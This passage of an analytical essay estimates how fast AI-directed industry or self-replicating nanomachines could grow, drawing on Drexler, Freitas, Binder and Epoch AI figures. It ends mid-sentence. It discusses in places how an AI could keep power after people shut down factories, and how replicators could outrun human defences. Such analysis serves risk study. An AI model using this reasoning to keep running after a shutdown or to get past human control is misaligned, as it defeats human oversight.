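Disposable designs work less well for machines that must run for a long time before the energy passing through them matches the energy used to build them. Binder estimates that this takes 16 days for an aluminium smelting cell and 151 days for a factory making silicon power chips. If both lasted a year, building them would add about 4% to the energy used per unit of output for the cell and 41% for the factory. If both lasted only a month, the figures would be about 50% and 500%.

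Precision machines are hard to make disposable because they become too inaccurate to use long before they break. A conveyor roller might still work after losing a millimetre of metal, but a lathe that has to cut within 5 micrometres can lose its accuracy after only 5 micrometres of wear. A worn lathe can also damage other machines, because it makes uneven gears and bearings that wear out sooner. Grinding machines, measuring instruments and chip-making equipment would probably have to remain durable, or at least easy to recalibrate, even if everything around them were cheap.

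Parts with long supply chains pose a similar problem. If the stock of machines doubles every three months, resources committed to a part six months before it starts work could have grown fourfold in that time if used elsewhere. Throwing the part away after a short life wastes that investment. An AI could avoid some of this waste by making arms and housings cheap and moving motors and computers from one robot to the next. In today's humanoids, the hands wear out fastest and are among the hardest parts to make. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that Tesla has increased production about tenfold in recent months but still struggles with the robot's hands, so it can hardly treat them as disposable yet.

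Disposable equipment also makes its owner depend on a constant supply of replacements. If people shut down the factories that make one-year solar panels, the existing panels would fail within about a year. Panels built for 25 years would keep supplying an AI with power long after the shutdown.

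## Why smaller machines can work faster

The limits on force, heat and wear described so far apply to machines large enough to see and handle. These limits change as a machine shrinks, because its parts travel shorter distances and can accelerate harder without breaking. Living cells already benefit from this, and the fastest-growing bacteria copy themselves in about ten minutes. Slow actuators would hold an AI back much less if it could build useful machines at that scale.

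### The scaling law

The engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out how machines change with size in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book about machinery with parts only a few atoms across. Suppose every length in a machine shrinks in proportion to L, while the stress in its materials (the force per unit of area) stays the same. The force on a part then falls as L², because it depends on the part's cross-section. The part's mass falls as L³, so its acceleration a rises as 1/L. The distance d that it has to travel falls as L. The shortest time for a move from rest to rest, 2√(d/a), therefore changes as

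t ∝ √(L × L) = L.

A machine a thousand times smaller can make a thousand times as many movements per second, even though its parts move at the same speed. If a large arm carries a part 1 metre in 1 second, a copy a thousand times smaller carries its part 1 millimetre in a millisecond.

The speed gained by shrinking a machine also depends on how its motor's force changes with size. Lecture slides by Wereley (2014), in *Micro- and Nanoscale Processes*, give the general rule that if the force changes as Lⁿ, the time a movement takes changes as L to the power (4 − n)/2. An electrostatic motor with a constant electric field has an n of 2, which gives the result above. The magnetic force between two coils has an n of 4 if the current density stays the same, so a smaller magnetic motor is no faster unless better cooling allows a higher current density.

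If each arm handles parts with a mass proportional to its own, a kilogram of arms a thousand times smaller moves a thousand times as much material per hour. Drexler, in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, compares ordinary factory machinery with machinery a million times smaller and arrives at a millionfold gain in output per kilogram.

### Heat, friction and wear at small scale

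Packing so much activity into a small volume produces a lot of heat. Force falls as L² and speeds stay the same, so power also falls as L². Volume falls as L³, so the power per unit of volume rises as 1/L. Union College's *Scaling of Classical Mechanical Systems*, a course page that tabulates Drexler's laws, gives about 4 million watts per cubic metre for a car's gearbox and 10¹⁸ for a nanometre-sized device.

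A large block of such devices could not run at full power. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) quotes the book's figure of more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre for its electric motors. At that rate, 100 cubic metres of motors would convert as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The book's cooling system removes about 10¹¹ watts per cubic metre. If all the power ended up as heat, motors running at full power could fill only a ten-thousandth of the cooled volume.

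Designers can avoid much of the heat from drag by running the machines slowly. Where drag is proportional to speed, a machine running at a tenth of the speed does a tenth of the work but produces only a hundredth of the heat per second. The tip of Drexler's proposed molecular arm would move at only about 1 centimetre per second, but the arm would complete a million operations per second because each one covers about 10 nanometres.

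Smaller machines wear out sooner, but they make the same number of movements before they fail. If pressure and speed stay the same, a bearing's surface recedes at a fixed rate, and a smaller bearing has less material to lose, so its life falls in proportion to L. Union College calculates that a part that lasts a year at ordinary size would last about 30 milliseconds if it were a billion times smaller. But the smaller part would also complete a billion times as many cycles per second, so relative to its mass it would produce as much in its lifetime as the large one. The scaling law alone therefore does not stop small machines from multiplying.

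Real micromachines do worse than this, because their surfaces are rough and tend to stick together. The Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular manufacturing, acknowledges in *Nanoscale Wear* that wear is one of the major problems for micromachines. In 2017, *Friction and wear in micro and nanomachines*, by de Boer, Shroff and colleagues, still treated reliable machines with touching parts as a goal. Supporters of molecular manufacturing reply that atomically smooth surfaces should slide with almost no friction or wear. The motor proteins in cells also wear out, according to Nano Daily, but cells continually replace their molecular parts.

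At the smallest sizes, heat also makes the parts shake. Drexler calculates that a part held with a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre jitters by about 0.014 nanometres at room temperature, roughly a tenth of the typical tolerance for placing a molecule. That leaves a comfortable margin if engineers can make the structure that stiff.

### From tiny parts to large products

A single molecular arm would be too slow to build anything large. Rintamaki calculates that an arm placing a million atoms a second would take 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 30 billion years, to build an object of 10²⁴ atoms. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) instead proposes a factory that contains many small fabricators and joins their products into larger ones.

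In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) calculate the timing of a factory that assembles small blocks into larger ones in stages. Each stage joins eight blocks into one twice as wide, so blocks grow from a nanometre to a metre wide in about 30 stages. By the scaling law, each stage takes twice as long as the one before it, so the first takes 100 nanoseconds and the last takes 100 seconds. A factory of 16 cubic metres finishes a 1-cubic-metre block every 100 seconds and so produces its own volume in about 27 minutes.

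That result depends heavily on the last and largest stage. The 100 seconds is an assumption. If final assembly took an hour instead, the factory would need 16 hours to copy itself, however fast its smallest arms worked. Drexler accepts this, and expects a complete system to produce about as much per kilogram as final assembly in an ordinary factory, so the millionfold gain applies only to making the smallest parts. A factory that makes smaller products can leave out the slow stages. Freitas and Merkle show that in this design the time to copy the factory grows with the cube root of its mass, so a factory with a thousandth of the mass copies itself ten times as fast.

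### How fast living things multiply

Biology offers better evidence than unbuilt designs, and in general smaller organisms do multiply faster.

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions |
|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a marine bacterium | 10 minutes |
| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | 20 minutes |
| Fast-growing single-celled algae | A few hours |
| Fruit flies | Days |
| Rats | About 6 weeks |

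Freitas and Merkle compared the replication times of 126 species and found that they roughly follow

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ M^(1/4) seconds,

where M is the mass in kilograms. The formula gives 53 minutes for a typical bacterium, 6.5 days for a 1-milligram fly and about three years for anything that weighs a tonne. Because mass changes as L³, an organism a thousand times shorter multiplies about 180 times as fast, a smaller gain than the thousandfold one in Drexler's law. They also plotted nine artificial replicators, but most of the large ones exist only as proposals. A 100-tonne lunar factory that NASA studied was supposed to copy itself in a year, while the formula gives ten.

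Small size is no guarantee of speed. Some bacteria deep in the ocean crust take years to double because they can collect so little energy. In *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025), Mehta and Kondev estimate how fast a replicator made of ordinary chemicals could double if it had all the food it needed. They imagine the quickest arrangement possible, in which every molecule builds a copy of itself one link at a time. The minimum doubling time is then

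T = N / (k e^(−ΔE/k_BT′)).

N is the number of links in a copy, about 7,400 for the proteins of a ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine. Building blocks drift through water to the right place at most k times a second. Mehta and Kondev derive k from Planck's constant, the masses of the electron and proton, and the temperature. For amino acids in a cell, it is about 2 billion. Only a small fraction of these encounters have enough energy to cross the barrier ΔE and form a link. The exponential gives that fraction, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T′ is the temperature.

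With a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, the minimum doubling time is about 480 seconds, close to the 600 that biologists observe in *Vibrio natriegens*. But at 0.4 electronvolts it is 10 seconds, and at 1 electronvolt it is about 3,000 years. Common reactions have barriers across this whole range, so the close match depends partly on the choice of 0.5. The calculation shows that doubling within minutes is reasonable for water-based chemistry, but it doesn't set a firm limit or cover machines that press molecules together instead of letting them drift into contact.

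### Flies and rats as guides to industry

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider how fast machines could multiply once nanotechnology replaced conventional robot factories. They think bacteria are probably too simple to rebuild a modern economy, so they look at the fastest-breeding animals with brains, which can at least act on what they sense. Fruit fly populations can double in days. Because flies are weak and have very limited minds, Davidson and Hadshar also use rats as a more cautious guide, and conclude that machine populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

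One objection is that rats cannot make steel or computer chips. A laboratory rat population also doubles in six weeks only because farms elsewhere grow its food, so a fair comparison would count the time needed to reproduce the farms as well. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the replicators could have instincts that make them stop multiplying and start building more complex machines, or could take instructions from an AI.

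The second suggestion weakens their reason for choosing animals with brains. If an AI supplies the instructions, the replicators need hands or chemical tools more than intelligence, and bacteria might be a better guide to how fast they could double. But this strengthens the industrial objection, because no known organism of any size makes the range of materials that industry uses. Flies and rats show that complex, self-copying things can double quickly, but they give little idea of how long it would take to copy a whole economy.

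### How heat limits spreading replicators

Drexler warned in 1986 that tiny machines able to feed on living things might spread out of control, a scenario later called "grey goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas tried to calculate how fast this "ecophagy" (eating the environment) could happen. He assumes a minimum replicator of 70 million atoms that copies itself in about 100 seconds. If energy were unlimited and heat were not a problem, its descendants could convert all the carbon in living things in about two hours. Travel would slow them if they started from one place, because wind would take weeks to carry them around the world. If they started from a million places, wind could spread them in only 40 minutes.

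Waste heat is a stricter limit. The Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer, so the last doubling of the replicators takes at least

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P).

Here E is the heat the replicators release, R the Earth's radius, T its surface temperature in kelvins and P the absorbed sunlight, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates heat, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Freitas calculates that replicators that warmed the planet by about 4 °C would need about 20 months to finish.

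Freitas's figure of 20 months is probably about ten times too long. It assumes that the last doubling releases 5 × 10²³ joules, which is 100 million joules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth. But only about 23% of that matter is carbon that could become replicators, and only half of those replicators appear in the last doubling. Freitas estimates that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. Using half of that for the last doubling reduces the 20 months to two. Earlier doublings at the same heat output take about another two months in total, so the whole heat-limited phase lasts about four months.

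| Warming | Last doubling, Freitas's energy | Last doubling, corrected energy | Whole heat-limited phase, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 64 years | 6 years | 13 years |
| 4 °C | 19 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 19 °C | 16 weeks | 11 days | 3 weeks |
| 92 °C (water boils) | 16 days | 1.6 days | 3 days |

The formula also assumes that the Earth reaches its new temperature immediately, but the oceans take decades to warm fully, so average temperature would give a poor warning of replicators. The heat they release would be much easier to detect. Warming the Earth by 4 °C takes about 10¹⁶ watts, some 500 times humanity's energy use. Replicators that consumed the plants on typical land within a day would release about 1,200 watts per square metre, more than the noon sun delivers. Freitas recommends watching for such hot spots continuously with infrared satellites.

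Freitas concludes that fast replicators could be detected by their heat, while slow ones would take many years, leaving time to find them by sampling soil, water and air. Plants would also replace part of what slow replicators consumed, regrowing between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter a year by his estimate. In the 0.1 °C case, the replicators would consume about 8% a year, so regrowth might keep up with them.

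The heat limit weakens if the replicators waste less energy. Freitas assumes 100 million joules of heat per kilogram built, but the growth yields that Mehta and Kondev report for single-celled organisms imply about 10 million. According to Rintamaki, Drexler's 1-kilogram factory would build its own mass in an hour while giving off 1.1 kilowatts of heat, or 4 million joules per kilogram. With 4 °C of warming, replicators as efficient as bacteria could finish in about two weeks, and ones as efficient as Drexler's factory could finish in five days.

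Replicators that run on sunlight largely avoid the limit, because the Earth would absorb most of that energy anyway. Freitas considers airborne ones that build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide, water vapour and nitrogen. They would block 1% of the sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it 3.5 hours later. Sensors that could detect them at a hundred-millionth of their final mass would give about 14 hours of warning. Freitas thinks defenders could then clean the air with tiny machines that drag nets through the whole atmosphere once a day, but they would have to place those machines at a million sites beforehand. In a mailing-list post, Finney (2000) questioned whether anyone could build such a replicator from those few elements, and Freitas himself calls it very difficult.

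His general conclusion, that every scenario he examined allows early detection, is therefore too reassuring. Detection also helps only if people have a way to respond. Most of the defences he describes are molecular machines, and Freitas and Merkle later wrote that effective countermeasures would take significant effort to develop and deploy. If an AI had molecular machines before anyone else, people might detect the heat but be unable to stop the machines producing it.

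### Whether anyone can build such machines

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued from 2001 that Drexler's molecular arms could not work. He said that a chemical reaction involves about ten atoms, that there is no room for enough "fingers" to control them all, and that the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that an arm needs to control only a few atoms at a time, and that experimenters had already placed single atoms. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won this exchange, but most of the new US funding for nanotechnology went to work closer to Smalley's.

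Experiments so far support little more than the first step of Drexler's programme. In 1990, researchers at IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms into the company's logo on a surface at 4 degrees above absolute zero. In 2003, a Japanese team used the tip of a microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back, at 78 degrees above absolute zero. Rintamaki lists four further steps: a three-dimensional structure, a motor, a machine that can assemble others and finally an object large enough to see. As of his 2024 review, nobody had achieved any of them by placing molecules mechanically.

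The predicted speeds are even less certain than the machines. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler claims that production systems could double their capital in less than 10,000 seconds, or about three hours. Szabo (1994) reported the criticism that such estimates count "operations" without properly specifying what each one involves. Rintamaki found the arithmetic plausible enough to be interesting, but notes that later studies of molecular computers found more sources of friction than Drexler had included. Ribosomes prove that programmable molecular assembly is possible, but they add about 20 amino acids a second, while Drexler's arm would perform a million operations a second, outside water and with much stiffer materials.

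A highly intelligent AI could improve the designs by simulation, but Drexler points out that the easiest structures to simulate reliably, which are stiff and diamond-like, are also among the hardest to make. Soft molecules such as proteins are easier to make but harder to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that an AI might learn much of what it needed from published experiments. Rintamaki doubts this, because a large machine would contain so many interacting parts that its designer would have to keep testing and correcting it. Rintamaki's view seems more likely for the first working machines, since people have published almost no experiments on moving parts of this kind.

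These experiments are slow partly because the tools are large. When Rintamaki planned to repeat the 2003 silicon experiment within three months, he called the schedule extremely ambitious. But a commenter on his review pointed out that today's microscopes place atoms slowly because large crystals move their tips, and a molecular arm would not have that problem. Once the first small tools worked, the scaling law would speed up the experiments too, so most of the delay would come before then.

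Drexler describes the route there as "lengthy yet accessible" and expects it to begin with proteins and other soft molecules. An AI could order and test many protein designs in parallel, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow in each round. Bacteria that double every 20 minutes take 10 hours to turn one cell into a billion. If a round of designing, growing and testing took a day, a hundred rounds that each depended on the last would take more than three months, however fast the AI could think.

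## How fast robots, factories and energy supply could multiply

Until someone builds molecular machines, an AI could expand only with robots, factories and power stations of ordinary size. People already make all of these, so there are records of how fast production has grown, but researchers have to calculate how fast it could grow if machines did all the work.

### Robot production today

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly yearly output had been doubling since 2022.

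| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is the fastest and the least reliable. It starts from a tiny base, and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity because few can do useful work yet. Denain and Rivière trust the trend for four-legged robots more, since customers already use them for inspection and security. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

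If a software breakthrough suddenly made humanoids useful, their makers would still need more factories. A builder in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to finish one, but can do it in 6 to 9 if cost doesn't matter. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars 8 months after construction began. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 10 square kilometres of floor space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, which is fewer than one large carmaker employs.

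Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The main exception is the precision reducer, a gearbox that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Current output of the two scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any.

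That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so production would reach the ceiling in two and a half years if it kept doubling every six months. The production line Tesla is designing to make 20,000 robots a week would alone need twice the world's current supply of reducers. Robots with more dexterous hands could each need three times as many reducers, which would lower the ceiling.

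Manufacturers can relieve this shortage because reducers are easier to make than computer chips. They need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres, and they don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and they think it could rise 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

### What wars show about rapid production

Denain and Rivière looked mainly at wars to find out how much a surge in demand can speed up manufacturing. The table gives the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each shock, and the doubling time that the second factor implies.

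| Product | Yearly factor before | Yearly factor after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
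| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

They conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Planes and tanks fall within that range, but the full range runs from 1.2 for drones to almost 5 for rubber. The rubber industry grew fastest because it started from almost nothing, and even with ample government money it took four years to build.

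Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand for capable robots surges at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030 they could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer production expands aggressively. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year without hitting any especially hard limit, because small workshops can assemble drones.

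In these estimates, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the industry. They leave out both a superintelligent AI directing the expansion and robots that build other robots. They expect robots building robots to shorten the timescales eventually, but only after the first few waves of production.

The wartime figures can also overstate how fast a whole economy could double. The United States doubled its output of fighter planes every eight months partly by taking over car factories. That works for one product at a time, but an economy trying to double everything has no spare factories to take over.

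### Two quick estimates of the first doubling

Once robots can do all the work of making robots, every new one adds to the workforce. In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long this workforce would take to double with machines no better than today's, if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies.

Their first method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using physical capital worth $5.4 trillion (the paper misprints both figures as billions). If they had produced only new factories and machines, the capital would have paid for itself in 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar treat this payback time as the doubling time. If new machines start producing immediately and don't wear out, the capital stock doubles sooner, in 0.69 times the payback time, or 1.4 years.

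The calculation leaves out the cost of labour, which is roughly half the total, but Davidson and Hadshar expect factories that run day and night to make up for that. They also think AI management could make the process two to four times faster, which would bring the estimate to a year or less.

The second method estimates how quickly a humanoid robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock could work three times as many hours, and expert direction might double its output per hour, so it would do $240,000 worth of work a year. A $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

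This estimate is too optimistic because the price is based on the maker spreading the cost of a factory over many years. If that period is normally ten years and the robots double every year, the price of each robot has to cover about ten times as much of the factory's cost. Building factories in weeks would raise costs further. Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to one to two years for these reasons, then lower it to about one year because AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making robots.

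Both results depend on large, rough adjustments, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar call the work a rough research note, and their appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

They expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. In most of the industries they looked at, production had to double between one and ten times before costs halved, and they estimate one to five doublings for robots. If robots cost half as much to make, they can multiply twice as fast. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the number of robots rises 512-fold in a little over five years, compared with nine years at a constant growth rate.

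The rule cannot hold indefinitely. In Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive case, the number of robots would be doubling in less than a second by the time they used 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth. Experience makes production cheaper, but it does not make concrete set or steel cool proportionally faster.

### Following the whole supply chain

Binder, who designed the one-year solar panels, used much more detailed data. The US government publishes input-output tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder notes that the economist Wassily Leontief used such tables in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

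The method appears in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts in which Binder asks how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. Let x be the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry. All output then goes to three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + λBx.

A lists the materials that each industry uses up, such as the steel in a car, and D lists the worn-out equipment it has to replace. B lists the buildings and equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so λBx is the new capital needed for every industry to grow at a rate λ. The largest λ for which no output is negative is the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann.

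How fast an economy can grow depends on the equipment in its whole supply chain. Suppose that in an economy that makes only steel and machines, a workshop that makes one machine a year contains half a machine's worth of equipment, and the mill that supplies its steel contains another half. Making one machine a year therefore requires one machine's worth of equipment, so the economy can grow at a rate of 1 per year. Counting only the workshop's equipment would give a rate of 2 per year.

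Binder assumes that robots and computers replace every worker, while industry otherwise uses the same methods as in 2017. The table gives the resulting doubling times in months. Each row adds a complication to the row above it. The middle column assumes emergency operation, in which plants run day and night but stop for maintenance.

| Included in the calculation | Emergency operation | No stops at all |
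|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 12 | 6.9 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 | 8.8 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 26 | 15 |

Germany, Japan and other rich countries give broadly similar results, so the estimate does not depend on some peculiarity of American industry.

Binder's figures also show that faster robots would shorten the doubling time only a little, because most of the capital in such an economy consists of buildings, furnaces, machine tools and power stations. The doubling time under emergency operation is 10.5 months, and infinitely fast robots would reduce it at most to 9.8 months, the figure Binder gives for free labour. If robots worked at a tenth of the speed, an economy would need ten times as many of them for the same work. Binder tested a case with at least as large an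 effect, in which both robots and computers cost ten times as much, and the doubling time rose to 18 months.

Fuel is a more serious limit. Binder estimates that the remaining oil could support an economy twice today's size but not five times. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do catastrophic damage to the climate. He therefore compared today's energy supply with an all-electric economy that runs on present-day solar farms. In both cases he left out equipment that serves only human workers, such as offices. The maximum growth rate was 1.15 a year with today's energy sources (a doubling time of 7 months) and 0.48 a year with solar power (17 months).

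Changing production methods would speed up growth. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets each industry choose among techniques that American firms have used since 1947. Older techniques used more workers and less machinery, which suits an economy where robot labour is cheap. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might be a better model than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more equipment. When he also assumes better management and less durable equipment, his central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. He describes this part as a grab bag of effects and is less certain of most of them.

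### Why the first doubling takes longer

An economy has to make the right mix of goods before it can grow at its maximum rate. Machinery is about 1% of US output today but would be 17% in the fastest-growing version of the economy, and construction would rise from 5% to 20%.

Binder calculates the changeover in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, keeping people's consumption at today's level. He measures size by energy output, because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital. At present operating hours, energy output takes about four years to double. Running every plant day and night would cut this to 2.4 years, but allowing for realistic construction delays brings it back to about four.

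After that, growth speeds up. If the economy invests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

Robots multiply sooner than power stations because the economy starts with so few robots. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year after full automation. He notes that this is comparable to Epoch's more aggressive estimate of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. The comparison supports only the early part of his curve, before robots build most of the new robots.

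### A limit from energy

Better technology could raise the growth rate further, so Binder also looked for a limit that would apply to any future industry on Earth short of molecular manufacturing. A power system that takes E days to generate the energy used to build it cannot grow faster than 1/E per day, even if energy is the only constraint.

Today's solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. Binder's thin plastic panels would take between 2 and 12 days, depending on whether the system includes batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. When he adds the factories that make the equipment and the time needed to build them, the shortest possible doubling time is 9 to 23 days. With up to 12 days of transport between one production step and the next, the doubling time is still between about ten days and a month.

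This is an upper bound on growth, because energy is only one sector, and such a bound can be far above the true rate. In Binder's figures for today's economy, oil and gas extraction alone would permit a growth rate of 9 a year, almost eight times the 1.15 that the whole economy could reach. If energy were free, the rate would rise only to about 1.5, a doubling time of five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. An economy could double in weeks only if someone redesigned the rest of industry as thoroughly as Binder redesigned the solar farm. He thinks mining and smelting would probably keep up, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains.

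Growth this fast would also soon run out of land. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power (18 trillion watts), and Binder's panels could supply about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth. Growing from 18 to 6,000 terawatts would take a little over eight doublings, or less than five months at 16 days each. The known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out much earlier, at around 100 terawatts, unless producers extracted iodine from seawater and found a panel design that needs no caesium.

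### How much delay slows growth

The payback time E does not take into account when builders spend the energy. Spending it τ days before a panel starts working multiplies its effective cost by e^(λτ), because the energy could have fed growth elsewhere in the meantime. The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

λE e^(λτ) = 1.

For panels that send their power 1,000 kilometres without batteries, E is 12.3 days and the average lag τ is 2.1 days, which gives a doubling time of 9.9 days. An AI that eliminated all lag, including both the waits between production steps and the processing time itself, would shorten the doubling time only to 8.5 days. Longer lags have a larger effect on the doubling time.

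| Average lag | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 days |
| 2.1 days | 9.9 days |
| 10 days | 14 days |
| 30 days | 22 days |
| 180 days | 63 days |

When the lag is much longer than the payback time, more productive equipment helps less. Halving E shortens the doubling time by 44% if the lag is 2.1 days, but by only 19% if the lag is 180 days. An AI facing a long lag would gain more from shortening it than from making equipment more productive.

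Whether an AI could shorten a delay depends on what causes it. Binder lists how long each step would take if robots were plentiful and materials never had to wait for a free machine.

| Step | Days | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Refining copper and nickel | 7 | A stronger current makes the metal grow in branching spikes |
| Installing batteries | 2 | Installation, first charge and the wait for sunrise |
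| Putting up power lines | 1.5 | Construction and testing |
| Laying panels | 1 | Layout and the wait for sunrise |
| Firing porcelain insulators | 1 | Heating and cooling in the kiln |
| Smelting aluminium | 1 | Time in the molten bath |
| Cooling cast steel | 0.75 | Heat loss to the air |

Copper and nickel refining takes the longest but hardly affects the average, because the parts it supplies contain only about 4% of the energy. Faster robots would help with construction, but they would not change when the sun rises or how fast the chemical reactions run.

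Transport could easily cause more delay than all of this processing. Materials go through two or three stages of transport between the mine and the solar field, so one extra day at each stage adds two or three days to the lag. Binder expects an AI to put factories close together and cut most of these waits to less than a day.

Factories take longer to build. Binder assumes that robots could build most of them in two to three weeks, and the hottest ones, such as aluminium smelters, in up to five, because a furnace lining cracks if it heats up too quickly. These estimates come from Claude, an AI model, and are among the least certain numbers in the calculation. They are far shorter than the six months or more that the fastest builders need for large plants today.

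### How much machine speed matters

A factory also has to repay the energy that went into its machines. In a stock that grows at a rate λ, the average machine is only 1/λ days old, so fast growth leaves little time for repayment. For the system with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre line, Binder's estimates lead to

λ(10.4 + 154λ) = 1,

with λ measured per day and no delays included. The 10.4 days cover the energy that goes directly into the power system. The 154 covers the machines that make, transport and install it. For each step, Binder multiplies the direct energy, expressed in days of the system's output, by the time the step's machinery must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. The sum is 154 days squared. The equation gives a λ of 0.054 per day, so the system doubles in about 13 days.

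If a machine working twice as fast does the job of two machines and takes no more energy to build, the capital needed is inversely proportional to speed. Doubling the speed of every machine then reduces 154 to 77. The table shows the results for other speeds.

| Speed of all machines | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| A tenth | 31 days |
| Half | 16 days |
| As designed | 13 days |
| Double | 11 days |
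| Ten times | 8 days |
| Infinite | 7 days |

Increasing machine speed a hundredfold, from a tenth of the design speed to ten times it, shortens the economy's doubling time by less than a factor of four. Slower machines slow the economy's growth, but slower growth also gives each machine more time to produce as much as it took to build, which partly offsets the loss.

Faster machines would cost more, because they need far more force and power and wear out sooner. The table leaves out this extra cost, so the benefits of high speed would be smaller than it shows.

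The table also changes the speed of every machine, including those without fast-moving parts. Aluminium smelting cells account for 30% of the 154, and their output depends on electric current and chemistry. The vehicles that deliver the equipment and the robots that install it account for 8%. If only these vehicles and robots ran ten times slower, the doubling time would rise from 13 days to between 15 and 16. Limits on how fast a robot can move safely would hardly slow the spread of such a system if its owner could build enough robots.

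### What economists doubt

No economy has grown nearly this fast. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, a post by an engineer, reports that South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13.2% a year at its peak, and that China's electricity production grew by 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007. At those rates, doubling takes more than five years. Binder attributes the gap to the limited supply of workers. A country that builds extra factories today has nobody to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment.

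Many economists expect AI to change this very little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Binder objects that such forecasts in effect assume AI will not improve beyond its 2023 abilities.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that the main benefit of automation has been to replace slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave, attributes around half of past growth to automation. But Jones and Tonetti argue that production depends on "weak links", the slow steps that hold back all the others. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their results that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become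 detectable only after 2100. According to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in their fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and so predicts at least 30%.

Jones illustrates the idea with software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy. If software became infinitely plentiful, people would be only about 2% richer, because they would still need everything else. By the formula for speeding up part of a task, making a share s of all work infinitely fast multiplies output by

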